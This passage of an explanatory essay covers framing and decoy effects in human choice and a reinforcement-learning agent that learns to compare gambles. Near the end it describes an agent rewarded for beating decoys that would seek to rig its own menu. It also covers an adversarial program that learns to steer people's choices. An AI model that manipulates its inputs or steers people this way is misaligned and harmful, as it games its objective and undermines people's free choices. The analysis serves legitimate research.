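and the steak is worth 8.1. The man still puts the same value on salmon, good steak and bad steak, which he might not if he cared about the menu for its own sake. He has only learned something about the cook.

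Noise-based explanations of context effects assume that nobody deliberately added the third option to the menu, whereas the diner's reasoning works only if good and bad cooks offer different menus.

### Information leakage

A speaker's choice of words can be evidence in the same way. Suppose a doctor says that 85% of patients survive for five years on a new treatment. If the usual survival rate is 70%, survival has gone up, and the doctor is likely to mention survival. If the usual rate is 95%, deaths have gone up, and the doctor is more likely to say that 15% of patients die. So when a patient who doesn't know the usual rate hears about survival, this suggests that the usual treatment saves fewer people, which is a good reason to prefer the new one.

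"85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is. A speaker's choice between them can still tell a listener something relevant to the decision, which Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call information leakage. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which frame the speaker used.

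The first evidence came in 2003, when McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked people to describe a four-ounce cup with two ounces of water in it. When the cup had started out empty, 88% called it half full. "Half empty" was more common when the cup had started out full. Listeners, in turn, were more likely to infer that a glass had been full if someone described it as half empty.

They also drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full". This was correct, because most people say "half full" anyway. Suppose that both histories are equally likely and that 60% of speakers would say "half full" even of a cup that started full. Hearing "half full" then raises the probability that the cup started empty to only 59%, while hearing "half empty" raises the probability that it started full to 77%.

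Participants in a questionnaire might guess what the researchers are looking for, so Sher and McKenzie also ran a version with real water. Each participant sat in front of one full cup and one empty cup. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water from the full cup into the empty one, and then to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. People were more likely to pick the cup that had started out full when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one.

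A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. In an earlier study, people playing research supervisors gave a team a bigger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie asked other people to write the description, and these writers were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong. A default can reveal an opinion too. People willing to donate their organs were much more likely to make donation the default when asked to set a policy, and people who read that policymakers had chosen this default inferred that the policymakers approved of donation. A third of the students in that research were unsure whether they wanted to be donors, so an implied recommendation could easily have mattered to them.

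### From inference to evaluation

None of this proves that the inferences cause framing effects. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, 2017) tested the link with 414 students. Each student in one group read that a high-school basketball player either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60%", and rated his value to a team from 0 to 10. A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player scores. Each student in a third group got one of these estimates as background, read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, and then rated him.

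| Measure | "Made" frame | "Missed" frame |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by people who saw one frame | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimate of a typical player's success rate | 42% | 49% |
| Rating by people who saw both figures and someone else's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

In the last row, "made" and "missed" refer to the frame seen by the person who supplied the estimate. The raters all read the same description of the player, yet their ratings still differed by about two-thirds as much as those of the first group. Inferences about typical players are therefore enough to produce a framing effect. These inferences could have a less rational source, since a positive word like "made" might create a good impression of the player, which lowers people's estimate of everyone else. Leong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that people make similar inferences about cups and dice, where neither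 description is flattering.

Their second experiment used professional basketball and a six-question quiz about it. If people use the frame to guess what is normal, those who already know should ignore it. The estimated gap between the frames shrank from 2.27 points for people with no correct answers to 0.56 for those with six. For a medical treatment, where knowing about basketball doesn't help, the gap was about 2.4 points at every quiz score. This is good evidence that people use the frame to guess what is normal, although a later analysis found the pattern only among women, with men showing no framing effect for basketball at any score.

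People who are better at reading between the lines should show larger framing effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested this with sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. Their 597 participants read a report of equal test results that compared either girls to boys or boys to girls, then had to say which group was naturally more skilled. Those who chose the group that the wording treated as the standard scored 80% on a separate test of what such sentences imply, compared with 70% for the others.

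But the wording did not make it true that boys are better at maths. It may reveal that a journalist thinks so, but the reported results were equal for girls and boys. A frame is evidence about its author's beliefs. It is evidence about the subject only to the extent that the author knows something the listener does not.

### Dynamic coherence

The usual test of rationality is whether people choose the same way in every context. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, consider this the wrong test when the context contains information. They ask instead whether choices are dynamically coherent, meaning that preferences change in step with beliefs. Write $V_c(x)$ for the value a person puts on option $x$ in context $c$, $b_c$ for the beliefs they form there, and $V(x; b)$ for the value they would put on $x$ in a neutral context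 if they held beliefs $b$. Dynamic coherence requires

$$V_c(x) - V_{c'}(x) = V(x; b_c) - V(x; b_{c'})$$

The left side is the context effect, and the right side is the effect of the beliefs alone. In the basketball experiment, these were 1.51 and 1.04 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Sher and McKenzie first used this test in 2014, on a puzzle about two job applicants with computer science degrees. Candidate A has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 programs in YT, a made-up programming language, while Candidate B has an average of 3.1 and has written 70. People who see only A offer a higher salary than people who see only B, but people who see both offer B more. Christopher Hsee, who devised the original problem, took this to mean that people give more weight to an unfamiliar attribute when they can compare two values of it.

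Sher and McKenzie propose that people use the applicants they see to work out what is normal. Participants don't know how many YT programs a typical applicant has written, so whichever number they see alone seems ordinary, whether it is A's 10 or B's 70. They then base the salary on grades. Someone who sees both applicants learns that A has relatively little experience. Participants' estimates of the applicant pool moved towards the applicants they had seen. When other people received these estimates and judged a single applicant, the salaries they set reproduced the reversal.

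The same reasoning can produce attraction and compromise effects. In a 1995 model by Birger Wernerfelt, shoppers know how their tastes compare with other people's but not what the market offers, so they assume the menu is a fair sample of it. A shopper with average tastes then looks for the middle of the range. If the menu has two beers, rated 50 and 70 for quality, neither is in the middle. Adding a decoy rated 40 makes the beer rated 50 the middle option, and that is also the beer the decoy is meant to favor.

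Drazen Prelec and colleagues measured how much of the attraction and compromise effects inference from the menu could explain. They asked people how their tastes compared with other shoppers', and how good each product on a menu was relative to the market. From the answers they calculated how much a third product ought to change people's choices. When the participants made their choices a week later, the effects were somewhat larger than predicted. The researchers concluded that inference accounted for most of both effects in their study.

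It is less likely to explain the effects that Wedell and Trueblood found, because their participants had all the figures they needed to judge each option and did not have to guess what was normal in a market.

Dynamic coherence is also a fairly lenient standard. It requires only that people's preferences fit their own beliefs, so someone whose beliefs are badly wrong can still meet it. Whether the beliefs are justified depends on how menus and descriptions come about outside the laboratory. The experiments on speakers provide evidence about how descriptions come about, but there is much less evidence about menus.

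### Menus that someone chose on purpose

How much a person can learn from a menu depends on who put it together and why. Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) propose in *The Intentional Selection Assumption* that people assume whoever gives them a set of options selected those options with a goal in mind. The idea comes from research on learning, in which people generalise differently from the same examples depending on whether the person who picked the examples knew the concept.

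The experiments used newspaper subscriptions. In the second, an online subscription cost $99, a print subscription $125, and a subscription to both also $125. Print alone was the decoy, since the combined subscription gave more for the same money. One group saw all three options as a normal offer. Another group saw the same three, but read that the website was out of date and that print alone should not have been listed, although they could still buy it. A control group saw only the online and combined subscriptions.

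Among people who chose either the online or the combined subscription, 18 of 30 took the combined one when the decoy was intentional, compared with 8 of 31 when it was accidental and 11 of 33 when there was no decoy. People who saw the intentional decoy also rated access to the print edition as more important.

If the decoy helped only by giving people an easy comparison, it should have worked equally well when it was there by accident. The result favours an explanation based on the seller's intentions, but it isn't strong evidence. There were only 97 participants, and in the first experiment, with the online subscription at $59, the difference was weaker and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The story about the website may also have made people doubt the price of the print subscription, or whether they could get it. Either doubt would weaken the comparison, even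 if people didn't think about why the seller had offered that option.

### Framing effects without information leakage

If listeners respond to a speaker's choice of words, the framing effect should disappear when the speaker had no choice. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people. The effect weakened consistently when the speaker and listener were in competition, but only occasionally when the speaker appeared less free to choose the frame. People seem to give more weight to whether they can trust a speaker than to whether the speaker chose the words. They may be following a habit that works in ordinary conversation, where speakers nearly always choose their words, but the framing effect would still be a mistake in these experiments.

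Framing effects also persist when the same person sees both frames. Researchers often separate the two versions with unrelated questions or a delay so that participants won't notice the connection. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago found in three experiments that the effects appear without these precautions. In a study that McKenzie and colleagues describe in a 2025 article, people rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat". Of these participants, 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed them the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed. Participants could no longer learn anything about the beef from the wording, but only 15% of them changed an answer.

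The disease problem is even harder for the leakage account to explain. In a version where each person answered both frames, 71% chose the certain option in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame. This 16-point gap is much smaller than the 50 points between Tversky and Kahneman's two groups, but leakage does not obviously explain even this. A speaker who talks about lives saved describes both the certain option and the risky one that way, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown why this should favour the certain option.

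They also defend these choices by arguing that preferences are often incomplete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without an exact price in mind, and may have no settled view on whether saving 200 people for certain is better than a one-third chance of saving 600. If neither option is better by the person's own standards, choosing differently in the two frames is not an error. This makes the switch permissible, but it does not predict that people will prefer certainty when they read about lives saved and risk when they read about deaths. The argument also doesn't apply to the beef ratings, because how lean the beef is compared with other beef is a question of fact.

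### The menu as an observation

A learning agent can use the menu as the diner does if the designer includes it in what the agent observes. Let $s$ be something the agent cannot see, such as the quality of the cook, and $m$ the menu or wording that it receives. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid m) \propto P(m \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The term $P(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the author, in situation $s$, would offer this menu or use these words. If the author picks by tossing a coin, the probability is the same for every $s$, and the agent should ignore the menu.

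It should also ignore the frog legs if bad restaurants start serving them to reassure customers. Once half of the bad restaurants serve them too, the probability of a good cook stays at 30% with or without frog legs on the menu, so the steak is worth 3 on average and the salmon is the better order. An agent with a fixed rule to order steak whenever it sees frog legs would keep ordering the steak, whereas one that estimates how cooks write their menus could correct itself after a few bad meals. A program that scores each dish without seeing the rest of the menu cannot use the frog legs in either case.

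## A reinforcement learning agent that learns to compare options

In the model of Howes and colleagues, the simulated chooser got every calculation and comparison without penalty. The agent that Chen and colleagues described in 2020 starts each choice knowing nothing about the options and is penalized for each piece of information it gathers. It learns by trial and error what to look at, in what order, and when to stop and choose.

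Chen and colleagues wrote two accounts of the agent. The preprint of June 2020 is for people who design machine-learning systems. In it, they note that artificial neural networks and reinforcement learning both draw on the study of brains and behaviour. They argue that designers can also learn from human choice, although it looks less promising as a model because people often choose irrationally, in 53 ways according to one textbook on decision-making. In some circumstances, they argue, designers should give reinforcement learners "the capacity to compare options".

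The 2021 conference version has nearly the same agent and most of the same results, but Chen and colleagues now present the agent as a theory of human choice. They keep only a few sentences of advice to designers, near the end, and add predictions about the order in which people gather information. They also warn that the model does not describe how people learn. Training only serves to find the policy that would be best for someone with given limits, and they claim that people's choices come close to that policy.

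The two claims need different evidence. If the agent chooses like a person, that supports the theory of human choice, but it doesn't give a designer a reason to build such an agent. A designer needs to know whether comparing options earns more reward than the alternatives.

### Twelve actions

Each episode is one choice among three gambles. The hidden state consists of six numbers, a probability and a prize for each gamble. The agent can take any of twelve actions. Chen and colleagues obtained the costs below by fitting the agent to human choices.

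| Action | Number of actions | What the agent observes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two gambles on probability or on prize | 6 | Greater, less or equal | −0.01 |
| Calculate one gamble's expected value | 3 | A noisy number | −0.1 |
| Choose a gamble | 3 | – | +10 if it has the highest expected value, otherwise −10 (2020); +1 or −1 (2021) |

The agent keeps a record with nine entries, one for each comparison or calculation it can make, and each entry stays blank until the agent has the result. Comparisons are sometimes wrong because, with a fixed probability, the agent gets an answer drawn at random from "greater", "equal" and "less". When that probability is 0.1, about 7% of answers are wrong, since a random answer is right a third of the time.

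A calculation for gamble $i$, with probability $p_i$ and prize $v_i$, returns

$$E_i = p_i^{\alpha}\, v_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{calc}})$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{calc}}$. The exponent $\alpha$ lets the agent misjudge probabilities consistently. At $\alpha = 1$ it uses the probabilities unchanged, while at $\alpha = 1.5$ it treats a 50% chance as 35% and a 10% chance as 3%.

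The agent is rewarded only for choosing the best gamble. Choosing one worth a cent less brings the same penalty as choosing the worst, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the chosen gamble beats a decoy. In the 2021 version, an agent that guesses is right a third of the time and gets −1/3 on average. If it knew that one gamble was worth more than another, choosing the better of the two would be right two thirds of the time and bring +1/3 on average. No single action gives the agent that knowledge, since each comparison covers only one attribute, but the gain is larger than the reward it would lose by taking many such actions.

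The change of reward between the two papers is hard to explain. When a right choice is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, a calculation with a cost of 0.1 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right choice by at least 5 percentage points. When the difference is 20 points, as in the preprint, half a percentage point is enough. Both papers report the same fitted costs, even though a given cost is ten times smaller relative to the stakes in the preprint. Chen and colleagues also tried costs of up to 1 per look. At that cost, an agent playing for +1 or −1 would do best to guess immediately, so the larger reward fits their tests better.

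### One episode

This example uses Wedell's gambles from the first section. Gamble A is an 83% chance of $12, B is a 67% chance of $15, and the decoy D is a 78% chance of $10. A beats D on both attributes, while B beats D only on the prize. The true expected values are $9.96 for A, $10.05 for B and $7.80 for D. The readings in this example are invented but typical for a calculation noise of 4. The steps are the ones the trained agent most often took on menus of this kind.

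| Step | Action | Observation | Reward (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate A | 10.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Calculate D | 9.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Calculate B | 11.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Compare the prizes of A and D | A's is larger | −0.01 |
| 5 | Choose A | – | −1 |

After three calculations, B is ahead by 0.2, which means little because each calculation is typically off by about 4. The agent then learns that A's prize is larger than D's. In training, all three gambles were independent draws from the same source, so a prize that is larger than another is probably above average. The agent therefore raises its estimate of A, leaves its estimate of B unchanged, and chooses A.

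This is wrong by nine cents, and the episode's total reward is −1.31. The agent would have done better on this menu without D. It learned to make such comparisons because they increased its reward on the training menus, where nobody had placed a decoy.

The agent's choice also depends on which comparison it makes. If it had compared the prizes of A and B, it would have found that B's was larger and probably chosen B.

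### Training and earnings

Nobody can compute the best policy for this problem exactly, so Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it. They used ACER (actor-critic with experience replay), a standard method in which one part of the network picks actions, another predicts how much reward will follow, and both learn repeatedly from stored episodes. The network receives only the record of observations, with no formula for combining a comparison with a calculation. Each agent trained on 3 million samples, whereas Howes and colleagues used billions of random menus. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

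In training, the gambles' probabilities were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and their prizes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 19.60, to match Wedell's experiment. Picking at random would earn 9.80 on average, and always picking the best gamble would earn 16.29, the highest average any agent could reach.

Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of agent. The integrated agent could use both calculations and comparisons, while the second could use only calculations and the third only comparisons. Without noise, all three earned close to the maximum. They earned less as noise increased, and the integrated agent earned the most at every level of noise.

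On these gambles, an agent with perfect comparisons and no calculations could get about 86% of the way from random earnings to the ceiling. This is a little surprising, because knowing how gambles rank on probability and prize does not always reveal which has the highest expected value.

The integrated agent's advantage is partly built in. It has every action the other agents have and can ignore any it doesn't need, so with ideal training it could never collect less reward than they do. The test shows that ordinary training also finds a policy that uses the extra actions well. It does not show that comparisons are more worthwhile than additional calculations. Testing that would require a calculation-only agent that could take several independent readings of each gamble and average them. Here the record has a single entry for each calculation, so a second reading apparently replaces the first.

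The earnings in this test are also the expected values of the chosen gambles, without the penalties for looking subtracted. Chen and colleagues write that the integrated agent achieves "higher cumulative reward", which would include those penalties. That is very likely true, because the penalties for comparing are so small, but the curves don't measure cumulative reward.

Some of the settings are also inconsistent. Both papers give the spread of the prizes as 5, which would put the ceiling at about 15.4. The preprint gives a spread of 8.08 for a later test, and that figure reproduces 16.29. In the test that varies comparison errors, calculation noise is held at 30 and described as a coefficient of variation of 0.3. That implies an average of 100, as in one of the tests by Howes and colleagues, but the average prize here is 19.60. These slips hardly affect the ranking of the three agents,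 but they make it hard to say how much noise an agent needs before comparison becomes worthwhile, which a designer would want to know.

### Matching human choices

To see whether the integrated agent chose like people, Chen and colleagues retrained it with different settings until its choices resembled those of Trueblood's students. They adjusted the two noise levels, the two costs and the exponent $\alpha$. With a calculation noise of 4, a comparison error of 0.1 and $\alpha = 1$, a single trained policy produced the attraction, compromise and similarity effects.

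Chen and colleagues say that they did not look for the best possible fit and do not claim to fit better than other models. They claim only that the agent can behave this way. The evidence supports this modest claim, but the agent can also behave in many other ways. Its attraction effect ranged from zero to more than 0.43, depending on the settings. Chen and colleagues regard this range as an advantage because it leaves room to fit individual participants. It also means that no average effect reported for people would have counted against the model.

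The match to Trueblood's data has another weakness. Her students had to add up testimonies, while the agent multiplies probabilities by prizes, so it may produce the same compromise effect for a different reason.

Choosing the decoy is the only clear error anyone can make in an attraction test. The fitted agent chose it about 2% of the time, and Chen and colleagues write that this is exactly the human rate. Huber's students did choose it 2% of the time, but Trueblood's students, whose choices the agent was supposed to match, chose it between 5% and 9% of the time.

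Wedell's gambles are a more natural test because the agent was built for this kind of option. The agent preferred the target in the same three decoy positions as people did, and showed no effect in the fourth.

To get this result, Chen and colleagues had to lower calculation noise from 4 to 0.5 and raise $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.5. Different people doing different tasks may well have different limits, but an eightfold difference in noise is large, and the low value fits poorly with the idea that people compare gambles because they calculate badly.

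The exponent restores some of the missing error. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the calculation returns about 9.1 for the 83% chance of $12 and about 8.2 for the 67% chance of $15, although the second is worth slightly more. The gap is larger than the noise, so the agent's readings consistently favour the safer gamble. The papers define the reward using the ordinary expected value, without $\alpha$, so the distortion affects only what the agent perceives. An agent could learn to correct for part of it by checking which gamble has the lower probability. In this fit, comparisons may therefore make up for a consistent misjudgement more than for random noise, which differs from the explanation Chen and colleagues emphasise.

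### Noise, cost and the order of looking

Chen and colleagues also separately varied the noise and the penalty for looking. The agent adjusted its looking as expected if it was weighing the value of more information against that penalty.

| Change | Comparisons | Calculations | Attraction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More errors in comparisons | Fewer | More | Weaker |
| Noisier calculations | More | Fewer | Stronger |
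| Higher cost of looking | Less information gathered overall | Less information gathered overall | Weaker |

The paper says at one point that the agent favours comparisons as observation noise increases, but this holds only for noise in the calculations.

They also consider the agent consistent with studies in which context effects shrink under time pressure. Like Howes and colleagues, they must assume that time pressure impairs people's comparisons more than their calculations, unless it acts like a larger penalty for each observation.

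The 2021 paper also reports the order of the agent's calculations and comparisons. The agent nearly always began with the three calculations, on both random and attraction menus, but its fourth step depended on the menu. On random menus, it chose a gamble in 55% of episodes and compared two prizes in 19%, while on attraction menus it chose in 8% and compared prizes in 92%. This is probably because the calculations usually leave one gamble clearly ahead on a random menu, whereas the top two gambles on an attraction menu are nearly equal, so another comparison is worth the small effort.

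The agent compared the prizes of A and D in 63% of attraction episodes and those of A and B in 26%. By the end, it had chosen A, the high-probability gamble, about three times as often as B. These proportions would make sense if the agent tended to choose A after seeing that A had a larger prize than D, and B after seeing that B had a larger prize than A, although the published figures do not link individual choices to the comparisons before them. If that is what happened, the size of the attraction effect depends largely on how the agent decides which pair to compare.

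The agent hardly ever compared probabilities, and it always calculated A first. The gambles are interchangeable in training, so the network must have come to start with A by chance. Ten separately trained agents would be unlikely to all start with A, which suggests that these figures describe a single trained agent.

This is the boldest of the predictions about people, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it conflicts with other researchers' views. Neil Stewart and others have argued that people mostly compare options and seldom calculate expected values. In an eye-tracking study by Takao Noguchi and Stewart, people looked back and forth between options more often than they looked at everything about one option. Chen and colleagues cite that study as a reason for letting the agent make comparisons. The trained agent nevertheless began with calculations, even though a calculation carried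 ten times the penalty of a comparison.

### Later models of costly looking

Several groups have modeled choice as a series of mental steps, each of which takes time or effort. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* models where people look and when they stop looking as a near-optimal policy. The simulated person estimates each option's value, tracks how certain each estimate is, and decides after each look whether to look again. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, apply the same approach to gambles and use machine learning to find the best shortcuts for someone with limited capacity to compute.

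*Understanding Human Choices as Computationally Rational Processes* (Chen, 2022), Haiyang Chen's doctoral thesis, supervised by Howes, extends this work. It reports that the three context effects can also emerge from a classifier trained to pick the gamble with the highest expected value. The effects can therefore arise without a sequence of looks, though a model needs that sequence to predict what people look at. The thesis also reports that the model, like people, shows context effects when the format of the options encourages comparison of their attributes. This may help explain why Frederick and colleagues produced the attraction effect with numbers but not with wheels or photographs. A further study extends the approach to the fourfold pattern of risky choice, in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely.

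Howes later worked with a Finnish group on *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues). The paper returns to the 2016 model, in which all the observations arrive at once, rather than using the sequential agent. It uses neural networks trained to approximate that model quickly enough to infer people's preferences from their choices.

Samuel Kaski, one of Howes's co-authors on that paper, then worked with others on a model of bad memory instead of noisy calculation. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulate a person who sees an object in one room of a T-shaped maze and must then walk to the arm that matches it. The person's memory of the object decays along the way. They do what is best given what they now believe, so what an observer sees as a wrong turn is a sensible response to a false belief. Zhu and colleagues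 wrote a program that estimates from the person's moves how fast the memory fades, and it recovered the true rate in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide whether a person needs only a reminder or needs to be told which way to go. The tests used only simulated people, and the program was given the layout of the maze and the form of the memory loss in advance.

Models of this type are no longer limited to a few actions. *CR-Eyes* (2026) describes an agent that plays Atari video games from the screen's pixels. At every step it moves both its gaze and the game's controls, so it has to learn where to look and how to play at the same time. It is meant to reproduce human eye movements and play, so it is closer to the 2021 paper than to the preprint's advice for designers.

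### When a machine would gain from comparing

Chen and colleagues added the noise to the agent's calculations. A computer that can read the figures 0.83 and 12 multiplies them without error, so it gains nothing from comparing options. The study's results support this, since the calculation-only agent performed almost as well as possible when there was no noise. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about human biases in general. It argues that systems with almost unlimited computing power for training and a task that hardly changes presumably gain nothing from imitating these biases, while systems in rapidly changing surroundings might.

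A machine's estimates can still contain errors that nobody added on purpose. A robot might judge two objects' weights from a camera image, or a program might estimate the value of several plans from limited experience. Comparison could help if the machine can tell which of two options is better on some attribute more reliably than by subtracting one estimate from the other. Whether it can depends on the particular sensors and estimates. Chen and colleagues assumed the answer when they gave the agent comparisons whose errors were independent of its calculation errors.

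Later accounts of their results sometimes omit these conditions. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), correctly reports that the benefit arises under noise. But it lists the two papers among cases where human-like irrationality is optimal for interaction between people and AI, although the agent chooses among gambles on its own and never interacts with a person.

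Comparing options can also be useful when the observations contain no noise. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 paper in which Simsek, Algorta and Kothiyal claim that most decisions in the video game Tetris are easy. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain the wider argument that simple rules can choose accurately when an option's value is a weighted sum of its features and one option is at least as good as the others on every feature. A program can then pick that option without knowing the weights.

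This use of comparison need not produce an attraction effect. If A beats D on every feature, the program can discard D, but it still has to choose between A and B on their merits. The effect appears only if the program also treats A's being better than D as evidence of how good A is.

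## The argument that an agent can use a human bias without having it as a goal

Chen and colleagues trained an agent whose choices shift towards whichever gamble a decoy favours, although its reward has no term for decoys. In the preprint, they write that this behaviour looks biased, but that the processes behind it "lead to gains in efficiency and therefore reward". In the conference version, they call apparent irrationalities "emergent consequences" of processes that favour higher-value policies. As general advice to designers, the argument has four steps.

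1. The objective scores the outcome of a choice. It gives an option the same score whatever decoys are on the menu and whatever words describe the option.
2. The agent cannot observe or compute everything that matters about its options, and the menu or the wording contains some of the missing information.
3. Therefore the policy that scores highest depends on the menu or the wording, although the objective does not.
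4. Therefore a designer should let the agent compare options, or include the menu in what it observes, and should leave the bias out of the reward.

The third step follows from the first two. Let $u(x)$ be the score of option $x$ and $o$ everything the agent has observed. The best policy picks the option with the highest $E[u(x) \mid o]$. A decoy doesn't affect $u$, but it can change $o$ and therefore which option has the highest expected score. If the agent already knows every $u(x)$ exactly, the decoy has no effect on its choice.

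The fourth step goes beyond what Chen and colleagues write, and it needs separate support. The first three steps show that a designer can get the benefit of comparison without rewarding the bias, but they don't show that rewarding it would do any harm.

### What a bonus for beating a decoy would do

In the earlier example, three options have values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. The agent has a noisy reading of each value and knows that the target beats the decoy. Its readings for the target and the decoy are both 20. Now suppose the designer has noticed that people favour the target and adds a bonus of 2 for choosing an option that beats another outright. The table shows how far the competitor's reading must exceed the target's before the agent prefers the competitor.

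| Error in each reading | Lead needed with the plain reward | Lead needed with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| None | 0 | 2.0 |

With the plain reward, the agent already gives the comparison the right weight. The bonus makes it count the same fact twice, and at an error of 5 it requires the competitor to lead by twice as much as it should. Better sensors do not fully fix this, because even with exact readings the agent rejects a competitor worth 1.9 more than the target.

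The bonus also gives the agent an incentive to seek decoys. If it can influence the menu, it will give up anything less than 2 to get a worse option next to the one it intends to choose. Given such a bonus, the canteen agent from the first section would ask for a sweeter cake on the counter and then take the ordinary one. An agent with the plain reward might also ask to see more options, but only to learn from them, so it would give up nothing for a cake that somebody had deliberately made slightly worse.

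### A test with exact values

To find out where a trained agent's bias comes from, a designer can give the agent the exact value of every option without penalty and see whether the decoy still changes its choices. For Chen and colleagues' agent, this means removing the noise in its calculations, the penalty for making them, and any distortion of the probabilities.

As in the experiments of Farmer and colleagues, the two main options must differ in value, because otherwise an agent loses nothing by always choosing the target. Wedell's gambles differ just enough, at $9.96 and $10.05. With exact values, an unbiased agent chooses the $10.05 gamble whichever decoy is present. A larger gap would be safer if the reward is the value of the chosen gamble, because imperfect training might not teach an agent to choose a gamble worth only nine cents more.

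An agent can fail this test even if its reward is free of the bias. Suppose it trained with a reading error of 5 and then receives exact readings of 20 for the target, 20 for the decoy (which is worth very slightly less) and 23 for the competitor. If it has no sign that the readings are now exact, it assumes they have the same error as before. It estimates the target at 22.0 and the competitor at 21.5, so it takes the target and loses 3. Retraining with exact readings should remove this habit, so the designer needs to run the test both before and after retraining.

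| Before retraining | After retraining | Source of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the decoy | Ignores the decoy | The policy's response to noise |
| Follows the decoy | Ignores the decoy | A habit from training |
| Follows the decoy | Follows the decoy | The objective, unless the retraining failed |

A designer could prevent the habit by varying the noise during training and including the noise level in the agent's observations. The agent could then learn to rely on comparisons only when its readings are noisy.

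The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI safety, describes a similar proposed experiment. Researchers would train a program by reinforcement learning in an environment where several different goals all produce good behaviour, then observe it in other environments to see which goal it had learned. The newsletter also reports a prediction that behaviour that was useful in training will continue after the original reason for it is gone, like the human urge for food.

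The simulated chooser of Howes and colleagues passes the exact-value test, since it made no reversals when its calculations were exact. But it never learned anything, so it could not have formed a habit. The evidence from the trained agent is less direct. Its attraction effect weakened as the noise in its calculations fell. Without noise it earned close to the maximum, but that does not show that the effect vanished, because an agent that always chose the worse of Wedell's two gambles would lose less than 1% of the possible value.

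### A reward that depends on the menu

The test can also miss a bias that does come from the objective. The reward in Chen and colleagues' study, for example, doesn't quite satisfy the first step of the argument. Only the best gamble on the menu earns the reward, so choosing a gamble worth $10 is rewarded when the alternative is worth $9 but penalized when the alternative is worth $11. A decoy worse than the target cannot change which gamble is best, so the reward is neutral in attraction tests, though it may not be for other menus.

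Suppose the agent knows that gamble A is worth 5. Gambles B and C each have a 40% chance of being worth something, 10 for B and 6 for C, and are otherwise worth nothing. The values of B and C are independent, and the agent cannot learn more about either.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Chance of being the best of A and B | 60% | 40% | – |
| Chance of being the best of all three | 36% | 40% | 24% |

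An agent rewarded for finding the best gamble chooses A when the menu has only A and B, but switches to B when C is added, even though it has learned nothing about A or B from C. An agent rewarded with the value of its gamble chooses A both times. The switch comes from the reward, but it would disappear if the agent knew all three values exactly, so we would wrongly attribute it to the policy if we relied on the test.

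This might have contributed to the agent's similarity effect. Two near-copies split the chance of being the best gamble on the menu, so each is less likely to be the best than an equally good gamble that resembles neither. It cannot be the only possible cause, because Howes and colleagues' chooser showed the similarity effect while maximising expected value. Repeating the experiment with the same noise, but with the value of the chosen gamble as the reward, would show how much the original reward mattered.

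### When the objective is unknown

All this assumes that the designer knows how the agent learned and can change what it observes. Someone who can only watch its choices is in a weaker position. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concludes that when an agent may be irrational in unknown ways, watching it in more environments cannot resolve the ambiguity about its reward.

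In the canteen example, an agent that takes the ordinary cake whenever a sweeter one is beside it might be maximising a reward that includes a bonus for choosing a cake that beats its neighbour, or it might have a reward for health alone and reason badly about neighbouring cakes. Both explanations predict the same choice on every menu, including menus with exact sugar labels. The test can distinguish them only because the designer of a machine can look up the reward and retrain the agent, neither of which is possible with a person.

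### Steering by whoever writes the menu

An agent that learns from its menu gives whoever composes the menu some control over its choices. The broader impact statement in Chen and colleagues' preprint mentions possible ethical benefits of better understanding human and machine decisions, but not this risk.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed how well a machine can learn to steer people. They first trained a neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict what a person would do next. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence this simulated person, and finally tested it on real people.

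In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options, and before each choice the adversary decided which options would pay out. It had to give both options the same number of rewards over the session, but people still picked the option it favoured about 70% of the time. An adversary can do this by placing the other option's rewards at moments when the person is unlikely to choose it, so the person never sees most of them. In another task, people had to press a button for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary rearranged the symbols, which increased people's errors by about a quarter.

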